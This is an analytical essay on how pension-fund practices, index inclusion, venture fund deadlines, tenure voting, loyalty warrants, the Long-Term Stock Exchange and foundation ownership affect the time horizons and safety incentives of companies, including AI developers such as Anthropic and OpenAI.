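*The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors* (Goyal and Wahal, 2008) tested whether funds gain from hiring and firing managers. It followed 3,400 American plan sponsors, the employers and other bodies behind pension plans and endowments, from 1994 to 2003. Sponsors hired managers who had been beating the market, and the managers then mostly stopped beating it. LeCompte's *Hiring and Firing Investment Managers* summarises the results from a 2006 draft. Managers of American shares beat their benchmarks by a total of 12.0% in the three years before a sponsor hired them and by 0.7% in the three years after. Managers of foreign shares kept more of their lead, with 15.5% before and 9.8% after.

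According to Institutional Investor's *The Futility of the Chase*, the managers sponsors fired were 3.3 percentage points ahead of their benchmarks three years later, while the newly hired managers were 1 point ahead. The published paper concludes more cautiously that sponsors would have done no worse by keeping the managers they fired.

Switching also costs money, because the new manager sells much of the old portfolio and buys another. Wahal, quoted in AZ Big Media's *Changing Investment Management Firms Costly*, puts this cost at up to 2% of assets. A consultant quoted by Institutional Investor puts it at 2 to 5%, including search fees. By the consultant's estimate, moving $500 million could cost $10 million to $25 million.

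*Absence of Value* (Stewart, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) also found, using 80,000 yearly observations from 1984 to 2007, that investment products to which sponsors added money went on to do worse over one, three and five years than those from which they withdrew it. In the newer study by Goyal and colleagues, which covers 5,245 decisions between 2002 and 2017, the chosen managers trailed the available alternatives by 0.93% over three years. Public pension funds accounted for all of the shortfall.

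This is strong evidence that funds react too much to recent returns, but it doesn't prove that they should never fire a manager. Some of the dismissed managers may have improved because losing a large client shocked them. Wahal thinks that firing a persistent loser can have a "discipline effect" on other managers. These studies also measure what savers earned, not whether the companies in the portfolios planned less far ahead. The best evidence on that is the work on impatient shareholders and cuts to research.

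### Longer contracts, different fees and in-house managers

The Kay Review, which the economist John Kay wrote for the British government in 2012, blamed short-termism on a loss of trust and badly aligned incentives throughout this chain. Kay recommended that Britain stop requiring listed companies to report every quarter, which it did in 2014. That may have relieved some of the pressure on executives, but a pension fund could still dismiss its asset manager after three poor years.

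A more direct remedy is for the fund to promise to keep its manager for five or ten years. The closest evidence comes from hedge funds, which often bar withdrawals for the first year and then allow them only once a quarter. Stein cites a study by Agarwal, Daniel and Naik that found that hedge funds with tighter restrictions performed better. The restrictions may let managers invest more patiently, or it may be that only the best managers can get clients to accept them. *Hedge Funds Signaling and Optimal Lockup* estimates that the average manager of a new fund gives up about 1.5 percentage points of return a year to build a reputation, and that withdrawal restrictions reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

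Trustees could also spread fees over several years. Suppose a manager who earns 20% of each year's gains makes $50 million for the fund one year and loses it all the next. She collects $10 million, even though the fund gained nothing over the two years. If the trustees measured the gain over both years, she would get no bonus. But this doesn't help much if she is mainly afraid of losing the client. In Stein's first example, a good manager already earns 5% more from the slow investment than from the smooth one if she can see it through, and she still avoids it. On his numbers, she would take the risk only if the advantage were nearly 10%, so a moderate change in fees might be enough in some cases.

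Large Canadian pension funds, such as the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, manage much of their money with their own staff. In Shleifer and Vishny's terms, this addresses the cause of the problem, because a chief investment officer who watches an analyst work every day can judge her skill without relying on last year's returns. Managing money in-house may not help if the trustees then judge the chief investment officer by last year's returns. Small funds also can't afford their own team. One that costs $20 million a year would take 0.02% of a $100 billion fund's assets each year, but 2% of a $1 billion fund's.

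The main objection to all these remedies is that they protect bad managers as well as good ones. Investors seem to take this risk seriously. Stein notes that closed-end mutual funds, whose investors can't withdraw their money from the fund, typically trade at 10 to 20% less than the value of what they own. He mentions Warren Buffett as an exception. Buffett invests through Berkshire Hathaway, a company whose shareholders can leave only by selling to someone else, and his reputation lets him raise money easily.

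Trustees could lengthen a manager's horizon and keep some power to dismiss her by offering a ten-year contract that they could end early only for stated reasons. These might include fraud, the loss of key staff or a change of strategy, but not poor returns alone. The manager could then avoid an AI developer whose carelessness she expected to ruin it in year eight, without risking dismissal for poor returns before then. She would still have no reason to avoid a developer whose carelessness would ruin only other people, unless the contract also required her to.

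### Index funds and newly listed AI developers

A pension fund can avoid choosing stock pickers by buying an index fund. The index fund's manager doesn't have to fear that clients will leave after the fund trails the index, because it rarely trails by much. But as long as a company is in the index, the manager can't refuse to buy its shares and can't sell them after bad news.

Intropic estimates that index-tracking funds could take up to 30% of the shares in Anthropic's offering by the end of 2026. A week before the listing, it had put the figure at 28%. At 30%, the funds would buy about 294 million shares, worth $24 billion at the offering price. That is less than 2% of the company, because Anthropic offered about 6% of its shares.

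They were due to buy most of them within five weeks. After the first day of trading, the index provider MSCI confirmed that it would add Anthropic at the close of 30 November, and FTSE Russell chose 21 December for its global indexes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* gives 11 December as the expected date for the Russell 1000 and 21 December for the Nasdaq-100.

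Index funds began buying very large, newly listed companies sooner this year because index providers changed their rules. Nasdaq used to require about three months of trading before a company could join the Nasdaq-100, and at least 10% of its shares had to be freely tradable. MoneySense's *When will Anthropic be added to index ETFs?* explains that in May Nasdaq dropped the 10% minimum and began admitting very large newcomers after 15 trading days. FTSE Russell made similar changes. Index funds now buy before a company has published many results as a listed business, so other investors have had less time to find its faults and lower the price.

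Other investors also buy early because they know the index funds will soon have to buy. In Khaleej Times' *From SpaceX to Anthropic, markets have a new playbook for mega-share debuts* (2026), analysts say this helped push up SpaceX's shares in the weeks after its June listing. A higher share price makes it cheaper for a developer to raise money for its next data centre, and this buying doesn't depend on how safe the developer's models are.

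The S&P 500 has a stricter rule. A company must have made a profit in its latest quarter and over its last four quarters combined, so Anthropic will have to wait at least a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock’s $1.5T Debut Won’t Immediately Move The Needle For Nasdaq*. Joining would probably bring billions of dollars of buying from index funds, and some from stock pickers too, because a manager who left Anthropic out could fall behind the index if the stock rose. The rule keeps savers out of companies that may never make money, but it also gives Anthropic another reason to become profitable quickly, for example by cutting safety research.

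### Venture funds and the ten-year limit

Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young private companies, avoid the withdrawal problem. Stein notes that they are effectively closed-end, because they would struggle to sell such stakes quickly to repay an investor who wanted to leave. But a venture fund usually lasts about ten years, sometimes with a short extension, and must then return the proceeds to its investors.

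Suppose a fund that opened in 2019 and has to close in 2029 bought a stake in an AI developer in 2023. The developer could list in 2028, or spend two more years on safety work and list in 2030, when its shares would be worth 20% more. Waiting would return about 9.5% a year, which an owner content with 5% would accept. But the fund has to close before 2030, so its managers will press for the 2028 listing. They may press for an even earlier one if they want a success to show investors before they raise their next fund.

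The fund's deadline matters less once a company has listed. The fund can sell its shares or hand them to its own investors, and the developer keeps the money it raised. Any damage comes from listing too soon and from what a company does to prepare. OpenAI's planned listing has already led the company to put revenue first, though it was short of money anyway.

An evergreen fund has no closing date, so its managers could wait until 2030, but its investors still need a way to get their money back. If they can ask for it every quarter, the managers will worry about withdrawals again, since investors might ask for their money when an AI developer in the fund delays its listing by two years.

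## Extra votes and other rewards for long-held shares

A company can reward investors who keep its shares, even though it can't change how pension funds judge their asset managers. Loyalty shares give their owner something extra after a set time, such as more votes, a larger dividend or a right to buy more shares. When the reward is extra votes, the arrangement is called tenure voting. In France, where tenure voting has a long history, a share typically gets a second vote once the same investor has owned it for two years, and loses that vote when the investor sells it.

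Supporters hope that investors will keep their shares for longer and that companies will then invest for the longer term. Either could happen without the other. A founder with extra votes might plan decades ahead while other shareholders kept trading as before. Or investors might hold their shares to earn the reward while managers still cut research to meet a quarterly target.

### How tenure voting differs from dual-class shares

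Meta has a dual-class structure: Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each because they belong to a special class, while a member of the public who buys an ordinary share has one vote however long she keeps it. Tenure voting uses a single class of shares, and in principle anyone can earn the extra votes by waiting. Becht (2024), in *Loyalty Voting Structures*, explains that for this reason some index providers accept tenure voting but exclude dual-class companies.

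An owner's power under tenure voting also depends on who else qualifies. Suppose a founder owns 25% of a company, other long-term owners have registered another 15%, and investors who haven't earned extra votes own the remaining 60%. The table shows the founder's share of the vote if long-held shares carry two votes or ten.

| Who has extra votes | Two votes per long-held share | Ten votes per long-held share |
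| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 25% | 25% |
| The founder only | 40% (50 of 125) | 77% (250 of 325) |
| The founder and the other registered owners | 36% (50 of 140) | 54% (250 of 460) |
| Everybody | 25% (50 of 200) | 25% (250 of 1,000) |

In general, if the founder owns a fraction s of the shares, other qualifying owners hold a fraction q, and each long-held share has m votes, then

founder's share of the vote = m × s / (1 + (m − 1) × (s + q)).

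The founder gains nothing if everybody qualifies and gains most if nobody else does. In practice, many of the most patient investors don't qualify.

### Why patient institutions miss out

Before a company can grant extra votes, it has to know how long each investor has held their shares. European companies mostly do this by requiring investors to register, which makes the shares harder to trade. Becht finds that most institutions, including index funds, can't register, so the extra votes go to insiders and large owners who don't need to sell quickly. He concludes from case studies in Europe and the United States that this is deliberate. In his view, tenure voting gives controlling owners much the same voting power as dual-class shares, in a form that politicians can defend as a cure for short-termism.

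American companies struggle to find out who really owns a share and since when, because nearly all their shares are in the name of Cede & Co., a partnership that holds them for the central depository. *Will Tenure Voting Give Corporate Managers Lifetime Tenure?* (Edelman, Jiang and Thomas, 2018) reports that companies commonly give shares held through brokers only the lower number of votes, unless the investor sends in proof that she has held them for long enough. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, an American exchange that once planned to require tenure voting, hoped to track holding times automatically.

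Tenure voting can therefore take power away from patient investors. If only the founder in the example qualifies for double votes, an index fund that has owned 10% of the shares for twenty years has 8% of the votes. This matters for safety because index funds are universal owners.

Some large long-term investors oppose tenure voting. According to Becht, Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and the asset manager BlackRock have consistently voted against it in Italy, Belgium and Spain. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a firm that advises investors how to vote, also recommends opposing it.

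### France's Florange Act

In 2012 the steel company ArcelorMittal decided to close its blast furnaces at Florange, in north-eastern France. The political row led to the Florange Act of 2014, which was meant to strengthen long-term investors against speculators. Until then, a French company had one vote per share unless it chose double votes, as more than half of listed companies had. Under the act, shares registered for two years would get double votes automatically from spring 2016, unless two thirds of the votes at a shareholder meeting were against it.

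*Loyalty Shares with Tenure Voting* (Becht, Kamisarenka and Pajuste, 2020) followed 104 large companies through the change. Before the act, 45 of them had one vote per share. Of these, 31 opted out of the new rule, with an average of 97.4% of votes cast in favor. The other 14 ended up with double votes, seven after a failed attempt to opt out and seven without holding a vote on opting out.

The French state was a large shareholder in most of the 14. Before the act, introducing double votes took a two-thirds majority, so an owner with 35% of the votes could not do it alone. After the act, the same 35% was enough to stop the other shareholders from opting out. A smaller stake could also be enough, since many shareholders don't vote. At the seven meetings where opting out failed, average turnout was 63%, so 21% of all the votes could have blocked it.

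The boards of Air France-KLM, Alstom, Engie and Renault all recommended keeping one vote per share, and all lost. In companies under state control, the average gap between the state's share of the votes and its share of the capital grew from 0.7 to 5.7 percentage points. The state paid nothing for these extra votes, whereas buying another 5% of a €20 billion company would have cost €1 billion.

Becht and colleagues looked for signs that companies and their shareholders had struck sensible bargains before the law interfered. The results mostly fit that idea, because companies went back to their old arrangement wherever no large owner could stop them. Families tend to choose double votes from the start. Among companies that went public between 2010 and 2018, 70% of those controlled by families had tenure voting, compared with 43% of those controlled by venture capital or private equity firms.

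Italy allowed double votes in 2014 to discourage its companies from moving their legal homes to the Netherlands, where the rules were looser. According to Becht and colleagues, a study by Emanuele Bajo and his colleagues found that in Italy, too, the main users were families who wanted to strengthen their control.

### Do investors keep their shares for longer?

A second vote is worth very little to someone with 0.01% of a company, since it is very unlikely to change the result of a vote. Tenure voting therefore gives ordinary investors little reason to be more patient, and it doesn't seem to make them so. Becht and colleagues found no significant difference in share turnover between French companies with and without double votes, either before or after the Florange Act. The average holding period got shorter at companies where the state was the dominant shareholder.

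Bourveau, Brochet and Garel (2022), in *The Capital Market Consequences of Tenure-Based Voting Rights*, found that French companies where long-held shares got double votes by default lost long-term foreign institutional investors, and insiders and families took their place. The rule was meant to reward patient owners, but it appears to have led some of them to leave.

The American evidence is older and more limited. Lynne Dallas and Jordan Barry studied twelve companies with tenure voting, most of which had adopted it in the mid-1980s. According to a summary by Edelman and colleagues, long-term ownership fell while the plans were in force, institutional ownership hardly changed, and six of the twelve companies later gave up tenure voting. Ten of the twelve were family-controlled, so the results are a poor guide to what would happen at a company with no dominant owner.

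Insiders at these companies also reduced their stakes. Extra votes are meant to encourage owners to keep their shares, but they can also let a founder sell shares without losing control. A founder who owns 40% of a company with one vote per share has 40% of the votes. If the company adopts double votes for long-held shares and nobody else qualifies, she can reduce her stake to 25% and still have 40% of the votes.

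Vos's *ECGI Roundtable Report on Loyalty Shares* covers a meeting of academics and practitioners at the European Corporate Governance Institute, a research network. It records an apparent consensus that extra votes don't lengthen the holding periods of institutions or private investors, but do help controlling shareholders resist short-term pressure from the market.

### Do companies invest for longer?

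Extra votes could still lengthen a company's horizon by protecting the people who run it. The French studies seem to contradict each other on how double votes affect shareholders. Bourveau and colleagues found that companies that got double votes by default had significantly worse share returns after the act than companies that rejected them. But Belot, Ginglinger and Starks (2024), in *Encouraging long-term shareholders*, found that share prices rose when companies newly adopted double votes and fell when companies opted out.

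The studies measured different things.

| Study | What it compared | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belot and colleagues | Share-price reactions to adopting or rejecting double votes | Positive for new adopters, negative for companies opting out |
| Bourveau and colleagues | Later returns of companies that got double votes by default and of those that rejected them | Worse for companies with double votes |
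| Becht and colleagues | Market value relative to assets before and after the act | No significant effect of the act |

Investors might have welcomed double votes at first and been disappointed later. But both of the stronger results have problems. Becht and colleagues criticise an earlier version of the work by Belot and colleagues, which measured price reactions when companies published the agendas for their shareholder meetings. They argue that most of the votes came as no surprise and that the agendas contained other news. Of the 48 companies in that version that switched to double votes, 36 did so automatically, with no vote for investors to react to.

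The poor later returns may be due more to the companies themselves than to the extra votes. In the sample of large companies, the 14 that switched already had the lowest valuations before the act. Becht and colleagues attribute this to the French state, a shareholder with aims besides profit. The act changed the rule for all companies at once, as a good natural experiment should, but it let owners decide which companies kept the new rule. Companies with a powerful state shareholder were likely to differ from the others regardless of the act.

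An earlier abstract of *Encouraging long-term shareholders*, by Belot and colleagues, suggests that double votes might help by encouraging long-term owners to do the costly work of monitoring managers, which benefits everyone else too. This is plausible for a small family firm, where somebody does monitor the managers, but less so for the state's stake in an airline.

A company's age may also matter. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Game of Votes* (2025) describes a study that sorted companies into four stages of life by their assets, staff, revenues and working capital. Companies that adopted tenure voting at an early stage tended to grow, while at later stages it mostly preserved existing control. But founders who expect fast growth have more reason to want the extra votes early, so tenure voting may not have caused the growth.

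None of these results shows that companies with tenure voting spend more on projects that pay off in ten years. The most direct evidence on harm to outsiders comes from Bourveau and colleagues, who report that the environmental and social performance of companies with default double votes got worse after the act. The state's role may explain some of this too, and ratings for pollution or labour practices don't measure the risk of a catastrophe. Still, very few studies of patient ownership look at outsiders at all, and this one doesn't support the idea that entrenched owners treat them better.

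### Paying patient investors in warrants

*L-Shares* (Bolton and Samama, 2012) proposes rewarding loyal shareholders with warrants instead of extra votes. A warrant is a right to buy a new share from the company at a set price. In the paper's main example, the company promises every shareholder one warrant per share, which she loses if she sells the share within three years. Shareholders who keep their shares can use or sell their warrants during the following three years. If the set price is $100 and the share trades at $150, each warrant is worth $50 to someone who uses it that day.

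Bolton and Samama see giving warrants to long-term shareholders as fair payment for a service. An investor who spends years pressing managers to fix a company bears the cost, but every shareholder benefits, including people who bought last week. Unlike a second vote, a warrant is also worth something to a small investor.

A few companies have tried similar rewards:

- Michelin, the tyre maker, gave shareholders one warrant for every ten shares in 1991, after cutting its dividend. The share price was about 115 francs and the warrants let them buy at 200, so the price had to rise by 74% before the warrants were worth using. Shareholders who stayed for two years got an extra warrant.
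- L'Oréal offered a 10% larger dividend on registered shares held for two years, but only on holdings of up to 0.5% of the company.
- Standard Life, a British insurer, promised one free share for every 20 that investors kept for a set time after it joined the stock market.

The cost of the warrants depends on how many shareholders keep their shares. If stable owners hold half the shares, and a fifth of the other half changes hands each year, Bolton and Samama's formula gives a three-year survival rate of about 70% for the warrants. A warrant that would be worth $20 without the risk of forfeiture then costs the company about $14 per share. Much of that would go to founders and index funds that never intended to sell, so the warrants are an expensive way to change other shareholders' behaviour.

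Tracking how long investors hold their shares is easier with warrants than with extra votes, at least in Europe. The company gives the original shares their own identification code, and a share that changes hands gets an ordinary code with no warrant attached. The investor can stay anonymous. But Bolton and Samama admit that a pension fund that changes its asset manager might get a new code and lose its warrants. Since funds often review their managers after three years, a fund could easily miss a three-year reward without deciding to sell its shares.

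Investors could also cheat by agreeing now to sell their shares at a fixed price in three years. They would collect the warrants while having no further interest in how the company did.

A more serious drawback for an AI developer is that warrants can give investors a reason to prefer risky plans. Warrants become more valuable when the share price swings more widely, which Bolton and Samama count as an advantage because it gives investors a stronger reason to hold on in turbulent times. An investor might have ten shares and one warrant to buy another for $100. A careful plan will make each share worth $150 for certain, while a reckless one gives an even chance of $300 or nothing. Her ten shares are worth $1,500 on average either way, but the warrant is worth $50 under the careful plan and $100 on average under the reckless one, so the reward for her patience makes her prefer the reckless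 plan.

### What it would mean for a founder-led AI developer

Edelman and colleagues conclude that tenure voting keeps managers in control if they retain at least 20–30% of the shares. They base this on a computer model of a contested vote in which a rebel shareholder owns 10% of the shares and some institutions follow ISS's advice.

The lower end of that range looks optimistic. When managers own 20%, other long-term institutions own 40% and ISS sides with the rebel, tenure voting raises the managers' chance of winning substantially, from 27% to between 40% and 44%, but they would still probably lose. If managers own only 3%, tenure voting often makes hardly any difference, because most of the extra votes go to other shareholders. The model's results also depend on long-term institutions getting their extra votes. Where they can't register for them, a founder needs a much smaller stake.

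The founders of Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX and Anthropic already have stronger protection through their special shares than tenure voting would give them. Anthropic's co-founders own about 10% of the company. If it had used tenure voting instead, with votes on every share, their voting power would have depended heavily on the number of votes per long-held share and on how many other owners qualified. With double votes and nobody else qualifying, they would have about 18% of the vote. With ten votes per long-held share, they would have about 53%, or about 17% if the owners of half the other shares also qualified.

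The co-founders would also lose votes by giving shares away. If they gave 80% of their equity to charity, as they have pledged, they would own 2% of the company. Even if they had ten votes per share and nobody else qualified for the extra votes, they would have about 17% of the vote, while the Class F share would still give them a majority. Edelman and colleagues like that tenure voting makes managers keep a large stake, because the managers then suffer from their own mistakes. At Anthropic, it would also have meant that the co-founders could not keep their pledge without losing control.

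It is probably too late for Anthropic to adopt tenure voting. The New York Stock Exchange treats introducing it at a listed company as an unfair cut in existing shareholders' votes, and Nasdaq has a similar rule. Most lawyers therefore think an American company can adopt it only when it first sells shares to the public. Some argue that a company could do so later if it gave every existing shareholder the higher number of votes at the start, but no listed company seems to have tried this by 2018.

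OpenAI, which expects to list in 2027, could still adopt extra votes for long-held shares, but it would have to decide when the holding period starts. French companies can count the years before the listing, which gives founders and early investors double votes immediately, or start everyone at zero. Of the companies that went public with double votes in the three years before the Florange Act, only one started everyone at zero, according to *Loyalty Shares with Tenure Voting* (Becht, Kamisarenka and Pajuste, 2018), an earlier version of their study. Starting at zero would at least give a pension fund that bought on the first day the same chance of double votes as an early backer, provided the fund could register its shares.

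Early backers with extra votes wouldn't necessarily be patient. Tenure voting gives investors extra votes based on how long they have already owned their shares, and someone who has waited ten years for a profit may be especially impatient to get it.

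## The Long-Term Stock Exchange

The Long-Term Stock Exchange (LTSE) is an American stock exchange for companies that say they plan far ahead. A company must follow an exchange's rules for as long as it lists its shares there, so an exchange could require extra votes for patient owners, known as tenure voting, or long holding periods for executives. LTSE originally planned to require tenure voting, but it now asks companies to publish policies that they write themselves.

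### From tenure voting to written policies

Eric Ries, a technology entrepreneur, proposed the exchange in the last chapter of his 2011 book, *The Lean Startup*. According to LTSE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, he had talked to hundreds of companies and concluded that going public pushes innovative ones into short-term thinking, because investors focus on quarterly earnings. He founded LTSE in 2016, and its backers included the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Founders Fund.

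Ries first planned rules, including tenure voting, that would reward investors for holding shares for a long time. LTSE planned to work through IEX, an exchange designed to frustrate some high-frequency traders. Quartz's *The company aiming to create a long term-focused stock exchange has applied* reports the objection that the rules would protect executives too much from their shareholders, which people also say of tenure voting in France. LTSE conceded that companies could adopt its rules without listing there, but argued that the rules would have more force if a regulated exchange enforced them.

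The SEC approved LTSE in 2019, but without the tenure voting requirement. The listing rule LTSE filed on 25 June that year, which SEC (2019) published for comment, covered long-term policies. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, welcomed this version, according to IR Impact's *CII backs long-term focus of new exchange’s rules* (2019). Dropping tenure voting probably made the exchange easier for such investors to accept. It also removed the only part of the plan that would have changed who holds power in a company.

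Trading on the exchange began in September 2020, according to Contrary Research's *Long-Term Stock Exchange*. The first two companies listed in August 2021: Asana, which makes software for managing work, and Twilio, which makes software that businesses use to contact their customers.

### What a listed company must do

A company listed on LTSE has to adopt and publish long-term policies consistent with five principles. The principles are very broad, and the large AI developers already do things that seem to fit them.

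| Principle | What a company should do | Existing practice that seems to fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stakeholders | Consider a wider group than its shareholders | Anthropic is a public benefit corporation |
| Strategy | Measure success in years and decades | SpaceX plans a colony on Mars |
| Pay | Align executives' and directors' pay with long-term performance | Elon Musk's award of a billion SpaceX shares depends on the colony |
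| Boards | Have directors oversee long-term strategy | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors |
| Shareholders | Engage with its long-term shareholders | Large listed companies regularly talk to their biggest investors |

Fortune's *Silicon Valley's Long-Term Stock Exchange finally lists its first companies* (2021) reports that a company's policies must cover which stakeholders it considers critical, what effect it has on the environment, and how pay fits its long-term plans. LTSE can delist a company that doesn't meet the standards.

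A company must have policies and maintain them, but it decides what to promise in them. LTSE tells companies that the policies can reflect "the practices and work that they are already doing", so a company can join without changing anything. LTSE defends this flexibility as a way to avoid imposing one model on very different businesses, which is reasonable, since a bank and a clothing website don't plan in the same way.

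It is also hard to show that a company has broken a vague policy. Suppose an AI developer publishes a policy of "putting long-term trust ahead of short-term revenue", and then releases a model early because it needs the money. The company could say that falling behind its rivals would have damaged trust in the long term, and LTSE would struggle to prove otherwise. If the policy had promised 60 days of outside testing before every release, anyone could check whether the company had kept to it. The five principles don't require a promise that specific.

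Delisting is a mild penalty. LTSE currently supports only dual listings, so its companies must also be listed on another exchange, such as the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq. The shares have the same ticker symbol everywhere, and the main exchange still sets their opening and closing prices. If LTSE delisted a company, the company's shares would continue to trade much as before. The company would lose some free services and the right to call itself LTSE-listed. It would also face public embarrassment, which might matter more than the other losses if the company had emphasized its principles.

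### Five years of listings

At least four companies have listed on LTSE. Asana and Twilio listed first, followed by ThredUp, which sells second-hand clothes online, and Bladex, a bank that Latin American central banks set up to finance trade. In December 2026 the LTSE home page featured Asana, Bladex and ThredUp but not Twilio. The page presents them as a "spotlight" rather than a full list, so Twilio's absence doesn't prove that it has left.

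LTSE also handles very little trading. In a filing about its fees, it put its share of American share trading at less than 1%, in a market with 17 exchanges where none has more than 15% (SEC, *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change*, 2026). Trading volume is a poor measure of LTSE's appeal to companies. Mondaq's *Securities Trading On The Newly-Launched Texas Stock Exchange* explains that an exchange can trade shares listed elsewhere without any action by the company, which generally can't object. The number of companies that have chosen to list on LTSE is a better measure, and it is tiny after five years.

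LTSE has tried to attract more companies by giving them free services. In December 2020 it proposed offering press releases, podcasts and listing ceremonies, according to SEC (2021). In 2022 it added help finding long-term investors. It extended that help from three years to four in April 2025, as PolicyRisk's *LTSE Extends Free Perks for Listed Firms to Four Years* (2025) reports.

On 31 December 2025 LTSE filed a plan for a larger expansion, which would give each company reports on its investors and a programme of online meetings with potential shareholders. It valued each service at about $150,000 a year. In April 2026 it extended the free period again, to five years, so by its own valuation a company could receive about $1.5 million of services. The services are optional and, according to the SEC's notice of the extension, not a condition of listing.

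LTSE told the SEC that it needed such services to compete with the larger exchanges, which offer similar ones. That may be true, but a company that lists to meet more investors has not necessarily become more patient. The December filing also withdrew the Long-Term Investor Platform, software meant to help companies understand their shareholders. According to the SEC's notice of that filing, no listed company was using it or had shown any interest in it. Companies may already have had better tools, but if they had joined mainly to find patient owners, one might have expected at least one of them to try it.

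### Has listing changed any company?

LTSE claims that listing helps companies resist short-term pressure and attract long-term investors, and it promotes a case study on how listing affected the quality of Asana's investors. These are an exchange's claims about its own product, and so few companies have listed that a proper statistical test is hardly possible.

The experience of two early joiners, Asana and Twilio, can't show whether LTSE makes companies invest more patiently either. Asana said it listed to align itself with people who "share a long-term view of our growth", so it already had that view when it joined. If it turned out to invest more patiently than similar companies, it might well have done so without LTSE. Technology shares also fell steeply in 2022, soon after both companies joined, and many technology companies came under pressure to cut costs. That pressure could easily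 explain a change in either company's spending.

There is also reason to doubt that listing on LTSE could change who owns a company. Anyone can buy Asana's shares on any American exchange at the best price available, and LTSE has no way to turn away a trader who plans to sell in an hour. It also advertises its narrow spreads, the small gaps between the prices at which investors can buy and sell. Narrow spreads save money for every investor, but they save the most for those who trade most often. Fang and others found that transient investors arrive when shares become easier to trade, which is the opposite of what LTSE wants. However, LTSE handles less than 1% of trading, so it can't do much to attract them.

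### The campaign against compulsory quarterly reports

LTSE may end up having more influence on companies that never list there than on those that do. Since 1970 the SEC has required American public companies, including those listed on LTSE, to report their finances every quarter. In September 2025 LTSE asked the SEC to let all public companies report twice a year instead. According to Cadwalader's *Revisiting Public Disclosure Frequency* (2025), LTSE argued that compulsory quarterly reports had made share prices more volatile and led companies to invest too little in innovation. Nasdaq had made a similar request earlier that year.

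The idea already had powerful supporters, including Donald Trump, who has long favoured half-yearly reports. The SEC consulted on them in 2018, during his first term, but didn't propose a rule. National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026) describes the rule the SEC did propose, on 5 May 2026. Each year a company would tick a box to choose quarterly or half-yearly reports, and it couldn't switch until the next year. The half-yearly report would contain the same kinds of information as a quarterly one.

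The change was still a proposal on 24 November. A group of professors at the Wharton School argued that the SEC had overstated the change's benefits and understated its harms (Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026)). The CFA Institute, which sets exams for investment professionals, and two financial advice bodies also object, warning that fewer reports would widen the gap between what companies know and what investors know (Almazora's *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (2026)).

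The evidence on whether frequent reporting shortens horizons is mixed. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam studied the decades before 1970, when American companies moved from yearly to half-yearly and then to quarterly reports, and found that companies invested less when they had to report more often. In Britain, however, investment changed little after quarterly reports became compulsory in 2007 or after they became optional in 2014.

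The British case is probably the better guide because it is more recent and includes the change the SEC is now proposing. But British quarterly updates could be short descriptions without full accounts, so they may have put less pressure on managers than American quarterly reports do. The American study is better evidence that detailed reports can affect investment, though investors in the 1950s had few of today's other sources of news.

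Many companies may not use the new option anyway. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* predicts that most large and medium-sized companies will keep reporting every quarter, because investors are used to it and loan agreements often require it. A company could also file its official reports twice a year but still announce earnings every quarter, which would give its executives as much reason as before to cut useful spending to meet a quarterly target. The pressure that finance chiefs described to Graham and colleagues comes from investors' expectations, which the SEC can't abolish.

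Less frequent reporting would also let AI developers wait longer to update investors on their risks, which American companies do in their quarterly reports. If a model caused a serious incident in July, a large developer that reports quarterly would have to update its account of the risks by about 9 November. One that reports half-yearly could wait for its annual report early the next year, unless the incident was one that companies must announce at once. Universal owners already know too little about these risks to act on them, and a delay of several months is long in a field where OpenAI's president has told staff to plan only six months ahead.

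The safety benefit is also uncertain. The SEC lists more time to develop new products as one possible benefit. A developer might use that time to test its models more thoroughly, but it might also release its next model sooner.

### SpaceX, Anthropic and the proposed safety standards

SpaceX and Anthropic both chose Nasdaq for their public offerings in 2026. Either could still add a dual listing on LTSE, which only accepts companies already listed elsewhere. Either company could probably satisfy LTSE's five principles by describing what it already does.

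The principles would have added little at Anthropic, which has stronger arrangements. Its trust can remove directors, whereas LTSE could only end a listing that the company doesn't need. LTSE would be more useful to a developer that wanted to commit to precise promises. For example, Anthropic could publish a policy that executives must hold their shares for five years after vesting, and LTSE could delist the company if it let them sell early. But Anthropic could make the same promise on its own website, and investors would notice if the company broke it. Losing $300,000 a year of free services would make little difference to a company of its size.

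LTSE has now proposed more demanding standards, announced in Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026), a press release of 1 December. They would require a yearly independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, with public reporting. This bears much more directly on catastrophic harm than anything in the five principles, under which a company describes its own intentions.

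The value of this examination would depend on who chose the examiner and what the examiner could see. A developer that picked a lenient firm, or wrote a risk policy that promised very little, could pass every year. The SEC also has to approve the standards. It normally has 45 days after publication to approve such a proposal, reject it or begin a longer review, and it can extend that period to 90 days.

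Even if the SEC approves the standards, they could bind only companies that list on LTSE, and no large AI developer has listed there. The developers most willing to join would probably be those that already allow outside examinations. A careless developer could decline to list, or leave LTSE after a bad report and keep its Nasdaq listing.

The standards would have far more force if Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange adopted them too, because a developer that lost its only listing would find it much harder to raise money from the public. Neither exchange has much reason to go first, because they compete for large listings and a company that disliked the rule could go to the other. The SEC avoided this problem with American clawback rules by making every exchange adopt them at the same time. It did so under an act of Congress, and would probably need another to do the same for AI safety.

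## Companies owned by foundations

A founder who wants a commitment that her successors can't undo can give her company to an industrial foundation, a non-profit that controls an operating business. Founders usually do this near the end of their careers, and under Danish law they can't take the shares back. By contrast, a company can leave the Long-Term Stock Exchange whenever it likes.

*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the brewer Carlsberg since 1882. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns just over a quarter of the drug maker Novo Nordisk but has more than 70% of the votes, because some shares carry extra votes. At the German engineering company Bosch, a foundation owns nearly all the shares, but a separate trust holds nearly all the votes.

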